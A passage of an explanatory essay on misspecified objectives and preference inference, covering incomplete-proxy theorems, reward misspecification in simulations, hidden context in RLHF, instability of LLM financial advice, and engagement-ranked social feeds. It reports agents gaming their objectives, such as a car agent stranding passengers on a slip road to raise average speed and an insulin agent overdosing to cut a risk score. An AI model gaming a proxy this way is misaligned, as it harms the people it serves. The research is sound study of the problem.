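| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and utility rise together, and anyone who checked the system then would conclude that the proxy worked. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes are equal, and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. The most utility is lost per unit of proxy gained at the end, where raising the proxy by the last 1% lowers utility by 12%.

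This happens because raising an attribute takes more resources the higher it already is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resources used on it. In the example this is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, with revenue at 3 and diversity at 6, a unit of resources adds twice as much utility when used on revenue as on diversity. When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, a unit used on revenue adds only a seventh as much as one used on diversity.

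Adding attributes to the proxy helps less than one might hope. Optimising a proxy that included three of the four would leave those three at 5.77 each and the fourth at zero. Utility would be 17.3, still below its starting value of 18.

### How bad it can get

In the example, utility stops falling at 14.1 because no attribute can go below zero. Theorem 2 covers cases where attributes can fall lower. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u.

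When the condition holds, there is no limit to the possible harm. For any incomplete proxy and any utility level u, however low, full optimisation brings utility down to u or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because when it fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the marginal cost of any attribute never approaches zero.

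When a proxy omits an attribute, the harm from optimising it can depend heavily on how low that attribute can fall. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers a world with happiness x and beauty y, where utility is x + y and resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Starting from (3, 3), maximising happiness alone lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25 if beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty can fall to −10, utility ends at −5.7, and if it can fall to −100, utility ends at −95.7. Lowering the limit on beauty from zero to −100 adds less than 0.1 to happiness.

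A household that invests £40,000 without borrowing can lose at most £40,000, but one that also invests borrowed money can lose more.

### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study ways to avoid these losses. One is to stop the machine from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, the recommender can use only its spare resources, which raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each and utility to 19.5. Every gain on the proxy now also raises utility. This approach is difficult because the machine has to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed.

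Another option is to let the person check at regular intervals how things have changed, then revise the proxy or switch the machine off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the machine sacrifices a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before the person can react. In that case, the safest choice is to switch it off at once.

The result improves if the machine is efficient, meaning that it never reduces an omitted attribute without putting the freed resources into the proxy. The person should then build the proxy from the J most sensitive attributes. Near the current state, any change that raises this proxy also raises utility (Theorem 3). By choosing again after each small step, the person can keep gaining until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people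 to respond and does not interfere with their revisions.

Combining both methods reaches the best state. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine keeps the other attributes unchanged. The recommender takes four steps. It balances revenue against diversity, then engagement quality against well-being, and then makes two smaller corrections that bring all four attributes to 5. Utility rises from 18 to 19.49, 19.97, 19.99 and finally 20.

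Neth objects that choosing the right proxy at every step requires measuring every attribute and knowing how much each one matters, and that anyone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. This is a strong objection to the guarantee of reaching the best state, but cruder revisions to the proxy can still help. For example, a client who tells an adviser about a house deposit gets a better plan without having measured how much each attribute matters.

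A more practical problem for financial plans is that a correction can come too late. Harford's account required 90 days' notice, so correcting his objective when the tax bill arrived would not have helped him. An annual review has the same problem if the client can lose the deposit between reviews.

### When an omission does harm

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but finds the condition in Theorem 2 both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it implies harm only if the floors are low enough. For example, if the world of happiness and beauty starts from (2, 2), maximising happiness alone raises utility from 4 to 4.25, even though the condition holds. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and an omission can still hurt someone whose utility has such a limit.

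Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. By Theorem 1, a machine that fully optimises the proxy must then leave the person worse off than if it had done nothing. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so it avoids having to assign numbers to a person's utility.

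The more useful test for personal advice seems to be whether losing something entirely would leave the client worse off than they are now, whatever the plan offered in return, because a client can answer that question. If Harford had started with £1,500 within reach, his ready cash would have passed this test whenever a surprise bill was likely enough to make the reserve worth keeping.

Neth also suggests measuring the loss from using a proxy. In the recommender example, the final state is 5.9 below the best possible one and 3.9 below the starting point. Discovering and using the true objective is worthwhile if the loss from doing so is less than 5.9, even if the designers would have been content to avoid the loss of 3.9. In the house deposit example, discovering the true objective takes a single question.

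These results describe where optimisation ends up, but not how soon the harm begins. The basic model also contains no uncertainty, and only the machine's actions change anything in it. A real client's finances may be getting worse because the plan is bad or because the client has lost a job. The theorems also assume that the machine can push the proxy to its limit, which is usually impossible in a financial plan with a fixed menu of funds.

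### Mentioning everything but weighing it wrongly

A proxy can also be too simple without leaving anything out. Neth gives the example of someone whose true utility is αx + βy, but who does not know the weights α and β and uses x + y instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not cover this case.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the objective leaves something out. In its model, human value and the proxy objective both rise with every attribute, and differ only in how they trade one attribute against another. Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimising it ever harder is certain to bring expected human value down to η or below, whatever the optimisation method.

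The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. Mentioning every attribute therefore guarantees only that the machine will end up somewhere on the frontier, possibly at its worst point.

Cross and colleagues imagine a software agent that runs a restaurant and optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Even with accurate data on both, if it makes the wrong trade-off between them, it buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

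In the recommender example, the worst points on the frontier put all the resources into one attribute and have a utility of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes can therefore reduce utility more than the one that omits two of them. Its weights would have to be very uneven, though, and ordinary errors in the weights are less serious. If the designers give revenue and engagement quality twice the weight of diversity and well-being, utility ends at 19. With three times the weight, it ends at 17.9, just below the starting point, and with ten times, it ends at 15.5.

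Using the wrong γ in a financial plan is an error of this kind, because the formula includes both return and variance and only the trade-off between them is wrong.

Another of Cross and colleagues' models shows that a high rate of agreement with people does not guarantee a good choice. Two trains approach a junction, and a software agent can set the switches in four ways. The agent's scores match people's judgements for three settings, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, which makes the trains crash. If it always chooses the setting with the highest score, it will cause the crash despite scoring 75% of the settings correctly.

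Cross and colleagues note that they proved only that such proxies exist, and that calculating their probability would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce. They also concede that such a proxy can drive human value to its absolute minimum only if the set of possible states has a rather unnatural shape. Their work gives good reason to doubt that an objective is safe because it includes every concern, but it is much weaker evidence that a typical error in the weights will ruin anyone.

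### Misspecified objectives in simulations

An older set of experiments gives some idea of how often different errors do harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained software agents on nine flawed objectives in four simulations, which covered traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar and a video game. They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

- **Misweighting:** the objective contains the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance.
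- **Ontological:** it uses a different concept for the same concern, such as average speed in place of average journey time.
- **Scope:** it measures the right thing in too small an area, such as congestion on motorways but not on local streets.

Financial advice can go wrong in each of these ways. An adviser may use the wrong γ, which is a misweighting. They may use variance to measure the danger of missing a payment, which is a different concept. Or they may count a client's savings but ignore their wages, which makes the scope too narrow.

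Five of the nine objectives led to worse results on the true goal. These were three of the four ontological errors, the only scope error and just one of the four misweightings. Longer training also made a second misweighting harmful. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the calculations above, in which moderate errors in the weights did less damage than leaving something out.

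Larger networks often produced worse outcomes. In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and its objective was to maximise the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but it left the passengers in the stopped car stranded. The objective and the true goal were positively correlated in most of the simulations, so measuring the correlation in advance would have been falsely reassuring.

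The blood sugar simulation is closest to the problem of unsuitable advice. An agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and its objective was to minimise a medical measure of risk. Larger networks reduced the risk further by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues then considered a poorer patient who wants the treatment with the lowest expected cost. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the larger network's treatment was more expensive overall. The same objective could still suit a richer patient, who might gladly pay the difference.

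### One objective for many people

That difficulty grows when developers train one AI model on the judgements of many people. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers. The developers fit a score u that predicts these choices, and then train the model to give high-scoring answers. The standard formula for the chance that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

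e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

The formula assumes a single score for everyone. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when choices depend on something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity. They call this hidden context.

One hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from low-income families. Training on these users' choices leads the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but may deprive poorer students of information they need to afford college.

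The same could happen with the £40,000. Suppose 80 raters have no large payment coming and prefer the plan with 62% in stocks, while 20 have a deposit to pay and prefer the plan with 36%. The larger share is worth £88 a year more to each of the 80. If the smaller share is worth over £352 a year more to each of the 20, it has the higher average value. But the choices show only which plan each rater prefers, and they would be the same whether the smaller share was worth £10 or £10,000 more to each of the 20.

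Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training on raters' comparisons of answers ranks the answers by Borda count, which here is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from these comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree in some cases, for example when the differences between raters act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. They tend to differ when one answer matters a great deal to a few people.

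The Borda count can produce odd results even when the majority is right. Suppose 60 raters rank a growth plan first, a balanced plan second and cash third, while 40 rank the balanced plan first, cash second and growth third. If the raters see only the growth and balanced plans, growth wins by 60 to 40. If cash is added, the balanced plan wins, because it is preferred in 40% of comparisons with growth and all of those with cash, an average of 70%, while growth averages 60%. The 60 could make growth win again by falsely ranking the balanced plan last. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

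Ranking by average utility could let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose estimating a range of scores for each answer. In their tests, variation between answers accounted for 89% of the total variation in scores when raters judged only helpfulness, and 77% when they judged only harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two sets of judgements without labels, the figure fell to 53%. Developers can tell from a wide range that an answer divides people, but not which side a particular user is on.

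A later paper, *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024), tries to preserve these differences by treating the preferences of different groups as separate objectives. It looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no group can do better without another doing worse. This excludes plans that are bad for everybody, but it does not settle which plan a given client should receive, since both the 62% and the 36% plan would qualify.

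*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that developers need comparisons of three answers, because pairs contain too little information about hidden differences in raters' preferences. For example, if raters split 50–50 on every pair of three plans, they may form two camps with exactly opposite rankings or hold all six possible rankings in equal numbers. Asking each rater to rank all three plans would distinguish the two cases.

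The missing information is sometimes easy to obtain. If a client mentions the £35,000 to a chatbot, the model can take it into account. Cases are harder when people do not realise that a fact matters, or cannot say how much.

### Ranking cancer treatments

Medicine has had a similar argument about whose values belong in a ranking. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and was trained by doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It took clinical details from a patient's record, searched the medical literature and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by survival statistics, but patients may also care about side effects or time at home. One person with a terminal illness may choose more chemotherapy, while another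 may prefer care that relieves symptoms.

Suppose one treatment offers 24 months of life, 10 of them with severe side effects, and another offers 18 months without any. Let q be the value the patient gives to a month with severe side effects, where a month without them is worth 1. The first treatment is worth 14 + 10q and the second 18, so the first is better only if q is above 0.4. Ranking treatments by survival alone amounts to setting q = 1 for every patient.

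McDougall argues that patients' values should determine how treatments are ranked, not merely how patients react to the ranking. Doctors using Watson could see each treatment's side effects and discuss them with the patient, but McDougall considers this too late because the treatments have already been ranked. A ranked list may also give the impression that the computer has found the right answer, and hide the fact that the choice depends on values. McDougall therefore calls for "value-flexible" systems that can rank treatments by each patient's goals.

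Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, responds that the criticism applies only to one version of one product. Machine learning could account for patients' differences, probably better than an overworked oncologist could. Di Nucci also distinguishes advice from decisions. Watson supplied evidence, but the doctor and patient still made the choice. If a ranked list puts pressure on patients, so does a human doctor who recommends a treatment.

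Di Nucci is right that nothing prevents such a system from using a patient's own weights. But advice and decisions are harder to separate than this reply suggests, because ranking a list by survival already involves deciding what matters. Di Nucci's better objection, at the end of the article, is that mixing patients' values into the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. In the example above, a doctor could avoid this by presenting the survival times and side effects separately and explaining that the order changes when q falls below 0.4.

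## Measuring what a person wants

To rank cancer treatments by a patient's values, a doctor has to find out how much the patient minds severe side effects. A financial adviser has to find out how much a client dislikes uncertainty. Researchers call this preference elicitation. The adviser can either ask the client, which yields what economists call stated preferences, or infer preferences from the client's behaviour, which yields revealed preferences. People's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Their behaviour is easier to observe in bulk, but it reflects both what they want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

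### The same client, two answers

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared the answers that the same US households gave in 2007 and 2009 to a Survey of Consumer Finances question about risk tolerance. The four possible answers ranged from no financial risk (1) to substantial risk (4). Among the 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that people ranked in the same order both times and 0 would mean no relation.

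The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds. But the average answer rose only from 1.72 to 1.83, and a study in Basel and Berlin, with a gap of six months and no crisis, found a similar correlation of 0.57. More than a third of its 171 participants changed their answers by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Bakshi and colleagues then tested how these changes affect advice from LLMs, which rely heavily on this one answer. They wrote two client profiles for each of 800 American households. Both gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, but one included the 2007 risk answer and the other the 2009 answer. For each profile, seven LLMs from five providers recommended what percentage of the client's financial assets to hold in stocks. The table shows the difference between the two recommendations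 in percentage points.

| Model | Average, all households | Households whose answer changed | Same profile submitted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

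The last column shows that randomness in the models explains little of the difference. Rewording the request also had little effect, even when the researchers told the models they had to act in the client's best interest.

For a client with £40,000, a 30-point change moves £12,000 into or out of stocks. Under the mean-variance rule, the client's risk aversion, γ, would have to rise from 2 to 3.9 to cut the stock share from 62% to 32%. Ticking the neighbouring box on a form can therefore have the same effect as nearly doubling γ.

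Younger clients received the least stable advice. The average difference was 20.4 points for people under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and a given change also altered the models' advice more for them, partly because the models limit how much older clients hold in stocks. Poorer households also received less stable advice, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, income and education.

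Bakshi and colleagues stress that they measured neither harm to clients nor whether any recommendation was correct. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the possible loss. If one of the two answers leads to the best plan for a client with £40,000 and a γ of 2, a plan 30 points away is worth about £117 a year less to that client. At a γ of 4, the loss is £233. These sums are modest, but they exclude any payment the client might miss after a crash.

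### How much weight one answer deserves

An adviser who knows that answers are noisy can correct for it. The correction comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed to interpret exam scores. It treats a client's answer x as the sum of a true attitude t and random noise e:

x = t + e.

If the noise is new each time, a person's two answers resemble each other only because of the attitude behind them. The correlation between the two answers then equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude. This share, called the answer's reliability, is 0.47 in the American survey.

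Age, income and the other facts in the profile also help to predict the answer. They account for 0.21 of the variation. Once the adviser knows these facts, 0.79 of the variation remains unexplained, and 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 of it reflects attitude. The weight that the adviser should give to the unexplained part of an answer is therefore

λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

Suppose we expect from the facts that a client would answer 2, but the client answers 3. The best estimate of the client's attitude is 2 + 0.33 × (3 − 2) = 2.33, about a third of the way from the expected answer to the actual one.

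To compare the LLMs with this standard, Bakshi and colleagues needed to know how strongly each would respond to an attitude it was sure of. They approximated this by adding a note that answers to the question are very reliable. Without the note, five of the models responded at least 96% as strongly as they did with it, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%. Under the correction, the figure should have been 33%. By this measure, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have.

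That conclusion rests on five assumptions. The noise must be unrelated to both the client's attitude and the facts in the profile. The correlation between repeated answers must measure their reliability, and the advice must increase linearly with the answer. Finally, a model's response to an answer described as reliable must show how it would treat the attitude itself. Bakshi and colleagues could not verify this last assumption, since a model might ignore the note about reliability or take it as an instruction to rely more on the answer.

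The assumption about repeated answers is also doubtful, because a real change of attitude between interviews makes an answer look less reliable than it was. If the reliability were 0.57, as in the Basel and Berlin study, λ would be 0.46. If it were 0.8, which is higher than Bakshi and colleagues have seen for any single question of this kind, λ would be 0.75. Six of the models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too far, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard. The evidence that the models overreact is therefore fairly strong, but how much they overreact is uncertain.

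Repeated answers also cannot reveal an error that a person makes every time. A client who always exaggerates their courage by one level would look perfectly reliable. The correction removes random noise but not constant bias.

### Three ways to steady the advice

Bakshi and colleagues first warned the models that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four people in ten give a different answer a couple of years later. The warning reduced the average difference between the two recommendations by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the models, and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the models gave less weight to the risk answer and more to the client's age.

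The warning also moved recommendations towards a generic middle portfolio. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk received an average recommendation of 22% in stocks, up from 4%. A client with £40,000 would then hold £8,800 in stocks instead of £1,600, and would lose £3,080 instead of £560 if stocks fell by 35%.

This may be an improvement for a client who ticked the wrong box, but if the client meant it, the model has overridden a sincere refusal. The warning indicates only how often people in general change their answers, not which kind of client the model is advising. Bakshi and colleagues point out that it is up to the client to state their risk tolerance, while age, income and wealth bear on capacity for loss.

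The statistical correction has a milder form of the same problem. If the facts predict 2 and the client answers 1, the estimate is 1.67, so it too assigns some appetite for risk to a person who has refused risk. Such estimates have the smallest average error across many clients, but the correction introduces an error for a client whose answer was right.

As a second remedy, the researchers included the Basel and Berlin participants' answers to three more questions, about how likely they would be to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The swings in advice shrank by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but for most models the differences between clients shrank about as much, so the models did not become clearly better at telling clients apart. They also became more cautious, with the average recommended stock share falling by 5.8 to 12.1 points.

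These questions asked about particular products, so they were not repeated measurements of the same attitude. In theory, averaging three equally good questions about one attitude would raise the reliability from 0.47 to

(3 × 0.47) / (1 + 2 × 0.47) = 0.73.

The weight on the unexplained part of the client's average answer would then rise from 0.33 to about 0.60, so the adviser would rely less on the client's age and income. Bakshi and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test it.

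The third remedy was a single clarifying question. For 200 households, the researchers showed the models the client's 2007 answer and a new answer one level away. The adviser then asked which statement was right and whether the change was deliberate. In one version the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, and in the other that it was a real change of mind. The table shows how far the average recommendation in each case moved from the average for a client who had kept the old answer.

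| Approach | New answer was a mistake | Client had changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Add the warning | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Ask the clarifying question | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

Ideally, the first figure would be close to zero and the second would stay large. The warning halves both because it gives the model no way to distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. The question removes almost all of the unwanted movement and preserves the response to a real change. The question worked about as well when the researchers put it and the reply into a single request, so the improvement came from the information rather than the conversation.

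This is a best case, because the researchers wrote both the question and the client's replies, and the replies were unambiguous. A real client may not know why they answered differently, and an LLM may not ask. The experiment is still a good reason to ask, since the question takes the client only a few seconds and the other two remedies helped much less.

### Inferring wants from behaviour

An adviser might try to avoid these difficulties by inferring clients' preferences from their existing investments. Bakshi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 100 households from the 2022 survey, giving the models every possible answer from 0 to 10 for each household. The recommended stock share was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at 10 than at 0. Based on what similar households actually owned, it would have risen only from 26% to 37%, so the boldest and most timid clients would get much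 the same advice. Bakshi and colleagues put little weight on this comparison because many households rarely adjust their investments, and their holdings may therefore reflect inertia more than preference.

Researchers can avoid inertia by giving everyone the same choices in an experiment, such as a series of lotteries. But these experiments give less consistent results than direct questions, even though direct questions are noisy. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. The average reliability was 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks, but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, although those about investment reached 0.33.

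Different measures also agreed poorly with one another, so Bagaïni and colleagues questioned whether they measure the same thing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a single γ in a formula. Someone may take more risk with a pension than with a house deposit, and averaging more answers would not turn these into one attitude.

Even an observer who knew everything a person would ever do might not know what that person wants, because different preferences can lead to the same action. Suppose a client sells all their stocks after a crash. They may be very averse to losses and have acted sensibly, or they may want long-term growth and have panicked. If the first kind of client has a risk aversion (γ) of 4 and the second a γ of 2, the second should hold twice as much in stocks.

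Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour in every situation, an explanation is any pair for which

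p(R) = π.

For any behaviour π and any R, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can always produce π whatever R is. More observations cannot identify R, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of π.

Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once a program contains the behaviour itself, three absurd explanations need only a few more lines:

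- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always chooses the worst option.

The true explanation is probably longer, because it must specify each bias and how strongly it affects each decision, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. They do prove that reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length as the original. An investor who wants to get rich and usually acts sensibly looks the same as one who wants to be poor and usually fails. An observer could not tell these two apart by choosing the simplest explanation.

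No adviser would take the second investor seriously. People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. An adviser who says that people who sell at the bottom of a crash have usually panicked is making one. The theorem is less worrying in practice than it sounds because shared assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. However, they may not settle whether the client was cautious or panicking, and the advice depends on that.

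Answering a question is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to answers too. An adviser who treats a client's answer as the client's attitude plus random noise is assuming what kind of mistakes the client makes. But this assumption is easier to check than most, because the adviser can ask again.

Developers of software that learns from behaviour often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip. The formula for this assumption is also used to train LLMs on people's choices between answers. If someone stays up scrolling through a social media app on nine nights out of ten, although they would rather sleep, the formula gives scrolling a score ln(9) ≈ 2.2 higher than sleep. A year of the same behaviour makes this wrong estimate more certain, because repetition averages out random slips but makes a habitual mistake look like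 a strong preference.

### Engagement as a measure of wants

Social media companies make this kind of inference on a huge scale. Their ranking systems predict engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent, and show people the posts most likely to produce it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to the host of a party where a guest has eaten almost a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping the host will move the bowl.

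Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a considered side, which thinks about the whole visit. They count only the considered side's preferences as what the user actually wants, though philosophers disagree about whether even considered preferences define a person's welfare.

Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. At first, items are worth v on average to the considered side. After each one, there is a probability q that this side still wants to continue. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but after each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side moves on to the next one anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The average visit lasts for

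1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items,

where the first term counts the items the user wanted and the second those that followed. The value of the visit to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If this is negative, the considered side decides not to visit. The table shows what happens as moreishness rises, with W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Further items | Length of visit | Value to the user |
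|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | no visit | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of visits would think it was steadily improving the service until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the content that maximises engagement always gives the user zero value. As long as a visit is worth anything to the user, the company can make the content slightly more moreish without driving them away.

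Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the company instead makes the content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9 with no moreishness, the average visit again lasts ten items but is worth 10 to the user. The company cannot tell from the user's behaviour during the visit whether the user gained 10 or nothing.

Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The value of a visit increases from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the visit lasts nearly 14 items. Engagement is then a useful guide at first but a harmful one later, much like the incomplete proxy for the content recommender.

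The company in this model wants to make users happy, not exploit them, but it fails because it misreads their behaviour. The model assumes that users can predict how much an average visit will be worth and stay away when it is not worthwhile. People who overestimate this could keep visiting when they would be better off staying away, so the real outcome could be worse than zero.

### Evidence from social media feeds

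Several field studies have found the gap that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, although its size varies. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment in which 742 people installed a browser extension, which hid rude or hostile posts from some of them for six weeks. Those people spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked people how much they would want to be paid for a task that involved reading similar posts. The overall results were mixed, but some toxic posts lowered people's welfare by this measure, which suggests that curiosity about an argument can make people click on posts they would want to be paid to read.

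For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They preferred the engagement-ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, a tiny difference. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

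Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by how much each user said they wanted them. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them from the engagement ranking, so a platform with more tweets might find civil ones from opponents. Still, ranking posts by what people say they want may reduce their contact with people who disagree with them.

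Some kinds of behaviour reveal more than others about what a person wants. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the personal values of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote those that matched less well (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a slight match.

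The posts that people liked or shared also tended to match their values. The posts they replied to matched much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people often reply to object. X's published code had given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes users as more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, but the figures suggest this only for Democrats' replies. Even that evidence is thin, since the study recorded 961 interactions from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that replies cause the mismatch.

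If engagement is a poor measure of what people want, a platform should be able to reduce it without making users unhappy. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

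Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, combined asking with observation. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read certain news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained two models to predict these answers from people's responses to other articles, including which ones they wanted to save for later. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to a set of articles and received a recommendation. One group's recommendations were based on what they would actually want to read, another's on what they would ideally want to read, and a third group's were random.

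The two models recommended different articles to 2,504 people. The model aimed at people's ideals was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the one aimed at their actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People chose to read the actual-preference model's article 52% of the time, compared with 40% for the ideal model's. All the participants then read their article, whether or not they had chosen it. Those in the ideal group enjoyed it less (3.52 out of 7, against 4.02) but felt more strongly that it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20). They were also willing to pay 19% more for the service.

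Participants read only one recommended article, so the experiment cannot show whether they would keep returning for personal finance tips. It does suggest a practical way around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Behaviour alone cannot reveal which preferences should count, so the researchers asked a few hundred people what they would ideally read. The trained model could then infer the ideals of thousands of others from their behaviour.

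## How well AI advisers fit advice to the person

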